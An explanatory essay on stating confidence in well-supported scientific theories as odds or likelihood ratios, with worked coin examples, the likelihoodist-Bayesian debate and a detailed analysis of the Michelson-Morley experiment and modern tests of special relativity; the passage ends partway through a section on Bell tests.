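# Reporting likelihood ratios instead of percentages for well-supported scientific theories

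## Odds, likelihood ratios and percentages near certainty

A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses predicted the same evidence. It is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. If an experimental result had a probability of 20% under a theory and 2% under its rival, the likelihood ratio is 10 in the theory's favour. Doctors use such ratios to interpret medical tests, and forensic scientists use them to report how strongly a DNA profile links a suspect to a crime.

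People usually state their confidence in a scientific theory as a percentage. A physicist might claim to be 99.9% sure of special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion. Percentages work well enough for a theory that is still in dispute. But when a theory has passed a century of tests, nearly everyone's percentage is just short of 100, and large differences in the strength of the evidence barely change it. A percentage also reflects both the evidence and how likely the speaker thought the theory was before seeing it. Some writers therefore recommend stating confidence as odds, which make differences between high percentages easier to see. Some recommend leaving out personal confidence and reporting only the likelihood ratio.

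### The odds form of Bayes' rule

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, or of a named rival. A 75% chance of rain means odds of 0.75/0.25, or 3 to 1, also written 3:1. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, in this case 3/4, or 75%.

Bayes' rule fixes how a probability ought to change when new evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E it reads

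P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

where the upright bar means "given". P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its posterior probability, afterwards. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis gives to the evidence. Beginners often mistake the likelihood for the probability of the hypothesis. A coin with two heads is certain to land heads, so the two-headed hypothesis has a likelihood of 1 after a single head, and nobody who sees one head should conclude that the coin has two.

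The remaining term, P(E), is a nuisance, because it is the probability of the evidence averaged over every hypothesis there is. Navarro (2023), in *A personal essay on Bayes factors*, removes it by comparing two hypotheses. Write the rule once for H1 and once for H2, and divide. P(E) appears in both lines and cancels:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = [P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

In words, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds.

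Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*. Someone rolls a die out of sight, and a bell then rings 20% of the time if the die shows a 1 and 10% of the time if it shows anything else. If the bell rings, multiplying the prior odds of 1:5 on a 1 by the likelihood ratio of 2 gives posterior odds of 2:5, or a probability of about 29%.

Bayes' rule does not specify the prior odds, so two people can apply it correctly, accept the same likelihood ratio of 100, and finish with different odds. Someone who starts at 1 to 10 must finish at 10 to 1, and someone who starts at 1 to 10,000 must finish at 1 to 100.

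### Six flips of a coin

Suppose a coin lands heads five times and then tails, HHHHHT. It might be a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, a fair coin, or a coin that lands heads 25% of the time. Each hypothesis gives the sequence a definite probability:

- 75% heads: 0.75⁵ × 0.25 = 0.0593
- fair: 0.5⁶ = 0.0156
- 25% heads: 0.25⁵ × 0.75 = 0.00073

Dividing the likelihoods gives ratios of 3.8 to 1 for the 75% coin over the fair coin and 81 to 1 for the 75% coin over the 25% coin. All three likelihoods are small because any particular sequence of six flips is improbable, but this doesn't affect the ratios. Despite the 3.8 to 1 ratio, the coin could be more likely to be fair than weighted. If only about one coin in a thousand is of the 75% kind and the rest are fair, the posterior odds that the coin is weighted are about 3.8 to 1,000, so it is almost certainly fair.

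*The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (Shafer, 2019) proposes explaining likelihood ratios as the results of bets, because even teachers of statistics misread ordinary significance tests and exaggerate their certainty. In the coin example, a gambler who believes in the 75% coin starts with $1 and bets at even money, the correct odds if the coin is fair. Before each flip the gambler stakes half of the current sum on heads, so a head multiplies the money by 1.5 and a tail halves it. After HHHHHT the gambler holds 1.5⁵ × 0.5 dollars, or $3.80. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a believer in one hypothesis would have multiplied their money by betting at odds that are fair under the other.

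### How percentages crowd together near 100

Suppose one physicist is 99.9% sure of special relativity and a colleague is 99.9999% sure. The percentages differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the odds, 999 to 1 and 999,999 to 1, differ by a factor of about a thousand. The less confident physicist would need new evidence with a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,000 to become as confident as the colleague.

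Ian Pollock argues for using odds in a 2011 post on the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking, with jurors as his example. Alice puts the probability of the defendant's guilt at 90%, and Bob puts it at 99%. Their odds are 9:1 and 99:1, so although they seem to agree, Pollock thinks they should still be arguing and that Alice should probably vote to acquit. Eve is 100% certain, which makes her odds 100:0, or infinite. If she meant that literally, she should accept a bet that pays her a penny if she is right and subjects her to unending torture if she is wrong. Pollock also likes odds because they bring to mind a bet that somebody could lose, and because people accept "5 to 1" as a rough judgement but may ask why "95%" isn't 94%.

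Taking the logarithm of the odds, called the log odds, turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm by ten gives decibels, the unit also used for loudness. A tenfold increase in the odds adds 10 decibels, and a doubling adds about 3. According to Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online mathematics guide, the physicist E. T. Jaynes also tried natural logarithms and found decibels easier for people to grasp.

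Arbital gives an example in which a hypothesis starts at even odds and gains five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. The probability rises from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%. The percentage-point increases shrink even though each piece of evidence is equally strong and adds one bit to the log odds.

| Probability | Odds | Decibels | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
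| 50% | 1:1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 9:1 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 99:1 | 20.0 | 6.6 |
| 99.9% | 999:1 | 30.0 | 10.0 |
| 99.99% | 9,999:1 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999:1 | 60.0 | 19.9 |

Getting from 50% to 99.9% takes 30 decibels of evidence, and so does getting from 99.9% to 99.9999%. The table has no row for 100% because the log odds grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. Yudkowsky measures the distance between two degrees of confidence in log odds, which gives the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. On this measure, certainty is infinitely far from any lesser degree of confidence, so no finite amount of evidence could reach it. Yudkowsky concludes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities, much as infinity does not count as a whole number.

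In *Einstein’s Arrogance*, Yudkowsky applies the same method to Einstein's later theory, general relativity. If it were a "29.3-bit hypothesis", with a prior of about 1 in 660 million, Einstein would have needed about 29 bits of evidence just to pick its equations out from the alternatives. It would be a strange coincidence if he had stopped with just enough evidence to do that, so he probably had good reason to be confident before anyone tested the theory's new predictions. The 29.3 figure is invented, but the example shows how bits put the improbability of a theory and the strength of its evidence on one scale.

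### What odds do not add

Odds and probabilities convert into each other exactly, as Yudkowsky himself stresses, so odds add no information to a percentage. A reader who sees 99.9999% can work out that it allows one chance in a million of error. Odds are easier to read, but an author could get most of that benefit by giving the chance of error instead.

Calculating the odds of a theory against its own negation is no easier than calculating its percentage probability, because both require knowing how probable the evidence would be if the theory were false. That may be impossible to determine. Titelbaum (2024) uses general relativity as an example, since it is unclear what would follow from the catch-all hypothesis, the bare claim that the theory is false. Odds against a named rival avoid this difficulty but ignore every other rival.

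Some people find odds harder to use than percentages. One reader who replied to Pollock wrote that odds are commonly used in English-speaking countries but hardly appear outside betting in Italy, Spain or Brazil, and a Brazilian reader agreed that they never feel very intuitive. Another reader objected that the bets people will accept depend on their wealth and their taste for risk as well as on their beliefs. Pollock suggested imagining a stake of about a hundredth of the sum that would ruin you.

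Each format also makes some mistakes easy. Someone who holds a claim at 25% and meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 against it may wrongly halve the figure to 12.5%. The calculation is easier in odds, where 1:3 becomes 1:6, which is one chance in seven, or about 14%. Probabilities, however, are easier to add. The chance that a die shows a number from 1 to 4 is the sum of four chances of one sixth, or four sixths, but adding four odds of 1:5 does not give the correct odds of 2:1. Pollock thinks that log odds lose all intuitiveness, while according to Arbital they should come naturally, because human senses respond to ratios of loudness or brightness and not to differences. Experiments with lay readers of forensic reports provide more direct evidence on such questions than either opinion.

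Yudkowsky's conclusion about 0 and 1 is too strong as mathematics. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. "Heads and tails on the same flip" must have probability 0, and so must the event that a number picked at random from a continuous range exactly equals a value named in advance. Yudkowsky concedes that without 0 and 1, mathematicians would have to rederive some standard theorems. Arbital keeps the two extremes for cases such as "X or not X" and treats them as special objects. The conclusion is still sound as advice about factual claims, which should never be given a prior of exactly 0 or 1 because no evidence could later change it. Statisticians call this advice Cromwell's rule, and it is fairly uncontroversial.

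### Sharing evidence without sharing a prior

Posterior odds, like percentages, depend on the speaker's prior. Odds of 999,999 to 1 are the speaker's prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so a listener who started with different prior odds cannot adopt the figure or see how much of it came from the evidence. A likelihood ratio leaves out the speaker's prior odds, so each listener can multiply it by their own.

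Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk's *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* shows what can go wrong when people exchange posteriors. Jane and James are examining a coin. Both begin with an 80% chance that it is fair and a 20% chance that it is weighted to land heads 75% of the time, and each flips it five times in private. Jane sees five heads, a likelihood ratio of 7.6 for the weighted coin, which raises her probability that it is weighted to 65%. James sees four heads and a tail, a ratio of 2.5, which raises his to 39%. The ten flips together have a ratio of about 19, which takes the prior odds of 1:4 to nearly 5:1, or a probability of 83%, higher than either of their estimates. If they shared only their posteriors, they might average them and settle on 52%. Jane could mistake James's 39% for evidence that the coin is fair, when his flips favoured the weighted coin and his figure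 was low only because of a prior she had already counted.

The same confusion arises when people describe each other. Someone who calls a colleague "fairly clever" may have watched the colleague do middling work for years, or may have heard two brilliant remarks and discounted them because most people are only fairly clever. A listener who already thinks highly of the colleague should lower that opinion in the first case and raise it in the second, even though the speaker states the same posterior judgement in both.

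Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. Two positive results from one laboratory do not count as two independent tests if the laboratory mixed up the blood samples. Salamon and Rayhawk warn that people who overlook this can pull one another to beliefs more extreme than the evidence justifies. The warning matters for established theories because hundreds of experiments may support one while sharing instruments, methods of analysis and background assumptions. Multiplying their ratios would then produce an enormous number that overstates the evidence.

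### Why decisions need more than a ratio

Making a good decision requires weighing each possible outcome by its probability, which a likelihood ratio alone does not provide. Arbital describes an HIV screening test whose positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 500. Among the blood donors in the example, roughly 1 in 100,000 has the virus, so a positive result raises the odds of infection from 1:100,000 to 1:200, or about a 0.5% chance. For a patient whose history had already put the odds at 1:10, the same result gives odds of 50:1, or a 98% chance. A doctor given only the likelihood ratio of 500 would not know whether to start treatment or repeat the test.

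Probability is also the better scale for judging how much a change in confidence matters. Log odds measure evidence well, but they overstate its practical importance when the probability is near 0% or 100%. Ten decibels of evidence will change many decisions if they raise a claim's probability from 50% to 91%, but almost none if they raise it from 99.9999% to 99.99999%, unless an error would be so serious that a one-in-a-million chance of it already matters.

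### Likelihoods in scientific papers

Most papers that test a hypothesis statistically report a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if some default hypothesis, usually "no effect", were true. Several writers want likelihoods reported beside it or in its place. Etz (2015) advises researchers to accompany any likelihood ratio with a plot of the whole likelihood function, which shows the likelihood of every possible value of the unknown quantity. For the coin tosses HHHHHT, the curve is p⁵(1 − p), where p is the coin's chance of heads. It peaks at 83%, and readers can use it to find the likelihood ratio between any two values of p. In *New revision of How to become a Bayesian in eight easy steps*, Etz passes on a more modest suggestion from the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Neil Mclatchie, to report a Bayes factor (a relative of the likelihood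 ratio) with every p-value. Researchers who try this are often surprised by how weak the Bayes factor can be when the p-value is below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance.

One advantage of likelihoods is that researchers can combine them across separate studies by multiplying. Lakens, in *Likelihoods*, considers three studies, each with an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it is not. Two find the effect and one does not. The probability of exactly two positive results is 0.384 if the effect is real and 0.007 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of about 54 in favour of the effect, though many readers would call the record mixed.

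Likelihood ratios also do not depend on when the experimenter had planned to stop. If the plan was to flip a coin six times, the p-value of HHHHHT for a fair coin is the chance of five or more heads in six flips, 0.11. If the plan was to flip until the first tail, it is the chance of five or more heads before a tail, 0.03. The same six flips are significant under the second plan but not the first, while the likelihood ratio is 3.8 to 1 under both. Critics worry that a researcher could keep flipping until the ratio looked impressive. But if the coin is fair, the gambler with the $1 stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the flipping continues. This limit holds only for a rival hypothesis fixed in advance.

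### Likelihoodists and Bayesians

Some statisticians and philosophers, known as likelihoodists, report only the likelihood ratio on principle. They include the statisticians A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall and the philosopher Elliott Sober. They rely on the law of likelihood, which says that evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it was more probable under that hypothesis. Many of them add that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours it. Royall proposed 8 as the mark of moderately strong evidence and 32 as the mark of strong evidence. Lakens illustrates such numbers with two bags, one holding seven blue marbles and the other holding seven marbles of different colours, one of them blue. If someone draws a blue marble from one of the bags, the likelihood ratio is 7 in favour of the all-blue bag.

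Bayesians accept the ratio and also want priors and posteriors. Royall, quoted in *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism*, objects that priors are "generally unknown and/or personal". Lakens quotes two other likelihoodists, Mark Taper and Subhash Lele, who do not care what a scientist believes and want to know "what you can show". The two camps disagree less than these quotes suggest. According to a theorem in *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism*, when hypotheses make exact predictions, the law of likelihood counts evidence as favouring H1 over H2 exactly when all Bayesians who agreed on the likelihoods and knew that either H1 or H2 was true would grow more confident in H1 on learning the evidence, whatever their priors.

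Scientists may not agree on the likelihoods. "This coin lands heads half the time, independently on each flip" implies a probability for any sequence of flips, but "This coin is evenly weighted" does so only with further assumptions about how somebody throws it. *Qualitative, Objective Likelihoodism* argues that nearly all hypotheses of scientific interest also need further assumptions, so likelihoods are more objective than priors mainly because more scientists happen to share them. Physicists share many of their likelihoods, but experts in other fields may share so few that two of them report different ratios for the same data.

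A likelihood ratio also doesn't measure whether either hypothesis is any good. Lakens imagines a coin that lands heads 50 times in 100 flips. The data favour a coin that lands heads 30% of the time over one that lands heads 80% of the time by 803,462 to 1, but they also favour a fair coin over the 30% coin by about 6,100 to 1.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo, in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), argues the point with an example from Royall. Someone shuffles a deck and turns over the top card, which is the ace of diamonds. This had a probability of 1 if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds and 1/52 if the deck is normal, so the likelihood ratio is 52 in favor of the trick deck, well past Royall's mark for strong evidence. Royall accepts that the card is evidence for the trick deck, and appeals to prior beliefs to explain why nobody should believe in it. Mayo thinks this reply concedes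 the problem, since anyone can invent a perfectly fitting rival after seeing the data. For example, after a coin lands HHHHHT, the hypothesis that it was bound to land that way has a likelihood ratio of 64 over the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

A Bayesian has a better answer than Royall's. Before anyone turned the card, there were 52 possible trick decks of this kind, one for each card, and no reason to expect the ace of diamonds. Each therefore had 1/52 of the total prior probability of a trick deck, which exactly cancels the factor of 52. This answer works, but it needs priors. A likelihoodist who won't use them can still insist on rival hypotheses stated before the data came in, which is often possible for theories in physics. Greg Gandenberger also objects, in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, that likelihoodist methods assess data as evidence but provide no guidance for belief or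 action.

### Exact predictions and adjustable parameters

The coin hypotheses above all made exact predictions, but many theories leave some numbers open, and the ratio then depends on how the analyst fills them in. A plain likelihood ratio compares two exact predictions. For HHHHHT, the ratio of a 75% coin to a fair coin is 3.8. A best-fit likelihood ratio sets each theory's adjustable parameters to the values that fit the data best. "The coin has some bias or other" then becomes an 83% coin, and its ratio to the fair coin is 4.3. A Bayes factor averages each theory's likelihood over its parameter prior, the spread of probability over the possible values. If every bias from 0 to 100% was equally probable beforehand, the Bayes factor is only 1.5. Etz, in *Understanding Bayes*, describes this drop as a penalty for flexibility, because the average includes all the biases that predicted the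 six flips badly.

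## Special relativity against a stationary ether

Special relativity and the ether theory it replaced both make exact predictions about light, so a plain likelihood ratio can compare them. Special relativity assumes that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity, and that light in a vacuum travels at the same speed, about 300,000 km per second, for all of them. It follows that a moving clock runs slow by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the clock's speed and c is the speed of light, and that a moving object shortens by the same factor in its direction of motion. The assumptions also determine how velocities combine. If a train moves at v and a passenger throws a ball forwards at u relative to the train, the ball's velocity relative to the ground is (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). *From Symmetry and Continuity to the Lorentz Transformation* (2026) derives this rule.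 The result is almost exactly u + v for a ball, but if u is c, the result is also c.

Most nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in the ether, a medium that filled all of space. As *Lorentz, Poincare, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (2025) explains, they usually took the equations that fixed the speed of light to hold for someone at rest in the ether. The Earth circles the Sun at about 30 km per second. If it moves through a stationary ether, light should take slightly different times to cover the same distance in different directions.

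### The experiment of 1887

Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference with an interferometer. A partly reflecting glass plate splits a beam of light in two and sends the halves along perpendicular arms. Mirrors return them to the plate, where they recombine and form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. If one half falls behind the other by a whole wavelength, the pattern moves by one fringe.

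If each arm has length D and the apparatus moves through the ether at speed v along one arm, light in that arm takes D/(c − v) to go out and D/(c + v) to come back, covering about 2D(1 + v²/c²) in total. Light in the other arm follows a slightly slanted path of about 2D(1 + v²/2c²). The two paths differ by Dv²/c². Turning the apparatus through 90 degrees swaps the arms and reverses the difference, so the fringes should move by 2Dv²/c², with D in wavelengths.

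The Earth's orbital speed is about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so v²/c² is only 10⁻⁸. Michelson had tried the experiment alone in 1881, with arms two million wavelengths long, which should have produced a shift of 0.04 fringe. He expected twice as much because he had overlooked the light's slanted path in one arm. Vibration in the city also meant he could see the fringes only for brief intervals, even at two in the morning.

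For the new attempt, Michelson and Morley, in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*, describe a stone slab 1.5 metres square and 0.3 metres thick, floating on mercury so that they could turn it without bending it. Mirrors at its corners reflected the light back and forth, making each arm effectively eleven metres long, or 20 million wavelengths of yellow light. The expected shift was therefore 2 × 20,000,000 × 10⁻⁸, or 0.4 fringe. They turned the slab continuously, once every six minutes, and read the position of the fringes at sixteen marks around the circle. They did this for six turns at a time, around noon on three days in July and on three evenings that month.

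They concluded that the shift was certainly less than a twentieth of the expected value (0.02 fringe) and probably less than a fortieth (0.01 fringe). The shift is proportional to the square of the speed, so the Earth's speed through the ether was certainly less than a quarter of its orbital speed and probably less than a sixth.

### Calculating the ratio

To turn this result into a likelihood ratio, we need to know how probable errors of different sizes were. Michelson and Morley gave no standard deviation, but we can use their two limits instead. We also assume that the observed shift was exactly zero and that the errors followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). The likelihood of a hypothesis is then proportional to exp(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance between its prediction and the result, s is the standard deviation of the error, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power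 x.

- Special relativity predicts no shift, so d is 0 and its likelihood is proportional to exp(0), or 1.
- The stationary ether predicts 0.4 fringe. If s is 0.02, the prediction is wrong by 20 standard deviations, or 20 sigma, and the likelihood is proportional to exp(−20²/2), or exp(−200).
- The ratio is exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷ to 1 in favour of special relativity.

If s is 0.01, the stationary ether's prediction is off by 40 sigma and the likelihood ratio is exp(800), about 10³⁴⁷ to 1. That is 3,474 decibels of evidence instead of 869.

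The two limits come from the same sentence of the 1887 paper, and the choice between them changes the ratio by a factor of 10²⁶⁰. Neither ratio should be taken literally, because both depend on the height of the bell curve 20 or 40 sigma from its centre, where nobody can check it. Experimenters check an error curve by counting how often errors of each size occur, and under a normal curve an error of 20 sigma or more occurs about once in 10⁸⁸ measurements.

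Real errors often depart from the normal curve much sooner. *International atomic clock comparison achieving 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ uncertainty* (2026) reports 1.09 million one-second readings of the frequency ratio between two clocks. About 1,500 of them were more than 4 sigma from the average, about 20 times the roughly 70 that a normal curve predicts. The physicists attributed the extra ones to disturbances on the optical fibre between the clocks, and these largely averaged out over longer periods.

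Two other error curves show how much this matters. The Cauchy curve and Student's t curve (here with five degrees of freedom) are also bell-shaped, but large errors are more common under them. If 0.02 or 0.01 fringe is the width of the curve, the ratios in favour of special relativity are:

| Error curve | Width 0.02 fringe | Width 0.01 fringe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 10⁸⁷ | 10³⁴⁷ |
| Student's t | 530,000 | 33 million |
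| Cauchy | 401 | 1,601 |

The Cauchy curve is too pessimistic for a careful experiment, since it implies errors of more than 20 widths about 3% of the time, but even it gives a ratio in the hundreds. We can safely report that the stationary ether's prediction missed by at least 20 times the likely error, and that this is strong evidence against the ether under any reasonable error curve. The exponent of 87 adds no reliable information, and the possibility of an unnoticed fault, like the one behind the faster-than-light neutrino report of 2011, limits the ratio further.

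The prediction of 0.4 fringe assumes that the Earth's orbital motion is its only motion through the ether. The Sun also moves, and in 1887 astronomers knew little about its velocity. Michelson and Morley admitted that the two motions might have nearly cancelled in July, "though the chances are much against it". The Sun's velocity is thus an adjustable parameter of the ether theory. If there was one chance in 1,000 of a near-cancellation, averaging over the possible velocities gives the stationary ether about a thousandth of special relativity's likelihood, so the Bayes factor is about 1,000 rather than 10⁸⁷.

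Repeating the experiment at another time of year can rule out the possibility that the Earth's orbital motion cancelled the solar system's motion through the ether. Six months later the Earth is moving in the opposite direction, so the two motions would add up to about 60 km per second and shift the fringes by 1.6 fringe widths. Michelson and Morley planned to repeat the experiment every three months for this reason. Later experimenters who worked in other seasons did not find the predicted shift either.

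### An ether that moves with the Earth

Michelson and Morley thought they had refuted the stationary ether of the French physicist Augustin Fresnel, but they did not conclude that there was no ether. They discussed George Stokes's theory, in which the ether at the Earth's surface moves with the Earth, and suggested repeating the experiment on a mountain top, where the ether might move relative to the apparatus. Like special relativity, a dragged ether that moves with the laboratory predicts no shift. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1, so the experiment alone does not favor special relativity.

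Other evidence does distinguish them. Astronomers have to tilt their telescopes slightly in the direction of the Earth's motion, as someone walking through rain tilts an umbrella. The tilt, called stellar aberration, is about 20 arcseconds, and its direction changes over the year. An ether that moved with the Earth would carry the starlight along, so no tilt would be needed. Stokes tried to avoid this by supposing that the ether flows without swirling, but the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz showed that such a flow could not also be at rest everywhere on the Earth's surface.

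Hippolyte Fizeau had found further evidence in 1851 by sending light through flowing water. The water added only a fraction of its own speed to the light. That fraction is 1 − 1/n², where n is the refractive index, or 0.43 for water, whose n is 1.33. If moving matter carried the ether along completely, the fraction would be 1. Fresnel had explained the partial dragging with a special assumption about the ether inside transparent materials. Special relativity gives the same fraction without that assumption. Light travels at c/n in still water, and combining this with the water's speed v under the relativistic rule for adding velocities gives c/n + v(1 − 1/n²), apart from terms too small to measure.

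In a third kind of ether theory, the ether is stationary and objects moving through it contract by just enough to hide the shift. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike tested this in 1932 with an interferometer whose arms had different lengths. If contraction were the only effect, the difference between the light's travel times along the two arms would vary as the Earth's velocity changed, but they found no such variation. In 1938, Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell measured the light from fast hydrogen atoms. *Modern Ives-Stilwell Experiments At Storage Rings* (2013) describes this as the first reported observation of moving clocks running slow. An ether theory with both this slowing and the contraction is Lorentz's theory, which makes the same predictions as special relativity and needs separate treatment.

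| Experiment | Stationary ether | Ether moving with the Earth | Stationary ether with contraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michelson-Morley | wrong | right | right |
| Stellar aberration | right | wrong | right |
| Kennedy-Thorndike | wrong | right | wrong |
| Ives-Stilwell | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The total ratio for special relativity over one rival is the product of the ratios from all the experiments in that rival's column. Multiplying the 10⁸⁷ against the stationary ether by a ratio that stellar aberration provides against the dragged ether would give a number that applies to neither theory. For the same reason, a defender of the ether cannot use a dragged ether to explain the interferometer and a stationary one to explain the telescopes.

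Multiplying the ratios also requires the results to be independent under each hypothesis. Independence is a reasonable assumption for an interferometer, a telescope and a beam of hydrogen atoms, which have hardly any sources of error in common. It is doubtful for the noon and evening readings of 1887, which came from the same slab and mirrors. It also fails if the ether theory treats the sun's velocity through the ether as adjustable, because a velocity chosen to nearly cancel the Earth's orbital motion in July also determines the prediction for January.

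### The newest tests

Modern versions of these experiments are far more precise. According to *Bounds on QCA Lattice Spacing from Data on Lorentz Violation* (2025), the best versions of the Michelson-Morley experiment now compare the resonant frequencies of optical cavities and limit any variation of the speed of light with direction to between one part in 10¹⁷ and one part in 10¹⁸. *Test of Time Dilation Using Stored Li+ Ions as Clocks* (2014) describes a version of the Ives-Stilwell experiment that used lithium ions moving at about a third of the speed of light. Special relativity predicts that clocks at this speed run about 6% slow, and the measurements agreed with its formula to 2.3 parts in a billion.

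The 2026 clock comparison used data from March and April 2025. It compared a clock at the National Physical Laboratory in the United Kingdom with one at its German counterpart, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, over 2,220 km of optical fibre. Each clock used a single ytterbium ion to keep a laser at a precise frequency, and after corrections the two frequencies agreed to within 5 parts in 10¹⁸.

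The physicists also looked for a daily variation in the frequency ratio. As the Earth turns, the two laboratories move at slightly different velocities relative to the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. If there were a true state of rest and special relativity's rule for moving clocks were slightly wrong, the ratio would rise and fall once per rotation. The size of this effect depends on a number, α, which is zero in special relativity. They found α = −2.4 × 10⁻⁹, with a standard error of 2.3 × 10⁻⁹. The uncertainty is almost five times smaller than in the previous best test of this kind, *Test of special relativity using a fiber network of optical clocks* (2017), which limited α to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

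This extra precision is almost irrelevant when comparing relativity with the old ether theories. If moving clocks did not slow down, α would have a magnitude of one half, about 200 million sigma from the measured value. If the errors are normally distributed, the likelihood ratio would have about ten quadrillion digits.

The new result matters more for a rival in which special relativity is only slightly wrong. Suppose that, under this rival, every α between −1.1 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ was equally probable before the experiment. The measured value is 1.04 sigma from zero, so special relativity has a likelihood of exp(−1.04²/2), or 0.58 of the maximum. The rival's likelihood averaged over its range is 0.26 of the maximum, so the Bayes factor is only 2.2 in favour of special relativity. The best-fit likelihood ratio is 1.7 in favour of the rival, because its free α can always match the measurement.

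These modest ratios also depend on corrections to the data. The Moon and Sun raise tides that slightly change gravity at the two laboratories. *International atomic clock comparison* notes that without a correction for this effect, the data would have contained a daily rhythm at 2.6 sigma. With normal errors, that would give a best-fit ratio of about 29 in favour of a spurious violation of special relativity.

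Many other experiments have looked for small violations of special relativity. *Data Tables for Lorentz and CPT Violation* (Kostelecký and Russell, 2008) collects the results, and its January 2026 update has 52 tables covering searches published up to the end of 2025. Kostelecký and Russell organise the results using the Standard-Model Extension, a framework that adds terms violating special relativity to the known laws of physics. A few measurements show weak signs of a violation, as expected by chance with so many measurements, but none has been confirmed.

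### Why "special relativity is false" has no definite likelihood

Someone who claims to be 99.9999% sure of special relativity is not usually thinking of the ether. The claim is that the theory is a million times more probable than its negation, which is a catch-all hypothesis. The negation includes every ether theory, every nonzero value of α and every theory that nobody has thought of yet. Its likelihood is a weighted average:

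P(E | not H) = P(E | R1) × P(R1 | not H) + P(E | R2) × P(R2 | not H) + …

where R1, R2 and so on are the rivals. The weights are their probabilities if special relativity is false, and the experiment does not provide them.

If the stationary ether and the dragged ether had been the only two rivals to special relativity in 1887, and the dragged ether had 90% of the weight, the absence of a shift would give special relativity a ratio of only 1.1 over its negation. If the dragged ether had 1% of the weight, the same data would give a ratio of 100. The real list of rivals is much longer, and completing it would require predicting all of future physics.

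Statisticians debated this problem in an exchange published in 1962, which the blog post *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. Leonard Savage suggested adding "something else" to any list of hypotheses. Its likelihood would be vague, but its probability would usually be very small. George Barnard asked how probable it is that a penny lands heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know. He thought likelihoods could set the odds between two stated hypotheses, but not the odds on one "as against the rest of the universe". Savage's proposal is a sensible way to manage one's own beliefs, but a physicist who follows it has to use judgement to choose the most important number.

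Sober accepts the limitation. Titelbaum, who raises the same problem for general relativity, quotes Sober on Arthur Eddington's measurements of starlight during the 1919 eclipse. In Sober's view, Eddington could say how probable the measurements were under Einstein's theory and under Newton's, but could not use them to say how probable either theory was.

Naming a rival solves the mathematical problem but makes it easy to claim too much. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, calls it a fallacy to treat data as good evidence for a hypothesis just because one of its many rivals predicted them much worse. For example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so it gives "90% of swans are white" an infinite likelihood ratio over that rival, but it hardly tests the 90% figure. The ratio would still be infinite if only 30% of the swans in a sample were white.

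Mayo wants researchers to report how severely they have tested a hypothesis, meaning how likely the test was to expose an error if there was one. This works well for α, because the alternatives are its other values. It doesn't solve the problem for special relativity as a whole, because nobody can calculate how likely an experiment is to expose an error that only an unknown theory describes.

### Bell tests, where the rivals form a defined class

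Physicists can sometimes test every theory of a certain kind at once, including theories nobody has written down. Bell tests do this for local realism, the view that particles have a definite value for every property that could be measured, and that measuring one particle cannot instantly affect another far away. In 1964 John Bell proved that no local realist theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics.

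The standard version, called CHSH after the initials of its four inventors, uses pairs of particles. Alice measures one particle of each pair and Bob measures the other. Each chooses between two measurements, and each measurement has two possible results, true or false. Under local realism, every pair has a definite result for each of the four measurements (X1 and X2 for Alice's, Y1 and Y2 for Bob's). These results can combine in 16 ways, so every local realist theory amounts to a list of 16 probabilities that add up to 1.

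In all such theories, if X1 equals Y1, X1 equals Y2 and X2 equals Y1, then X2 must equal Y2. The probability that X2 and Y2 differ therefore cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that the other three pairs differ. For suitably prepared particles, quantum mechanics predicts a probability of 0.8536 that X2 and Y2 differ and 0.1464 for each of the other pairs, which add up to 0.4392.

van Dam, Gill and Grünwald, in *The statistical strength of nonlocality proofs*, calculated how much evidence each trial of such an experiment provides. They let the local realist choose whichever theory comes closest to the quantum predictions. For CHSH, this theory replaces 0.8536 with 0.75 and 0.1464 with 0.25. In each trial, the result that quantum mechanics makes more probable has a likelihood ratio of 0.8536/0.75 in its favour, which is worth 0.1866 bits. The other result has a ratio of 0.1464/0.25,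 which takes away 0.7716 bits. If quantum mechanics is right, the average gain per trial is

0.8536 × 0.1866 − 0.1464 × 0.7716 ≈ 0.046 bits

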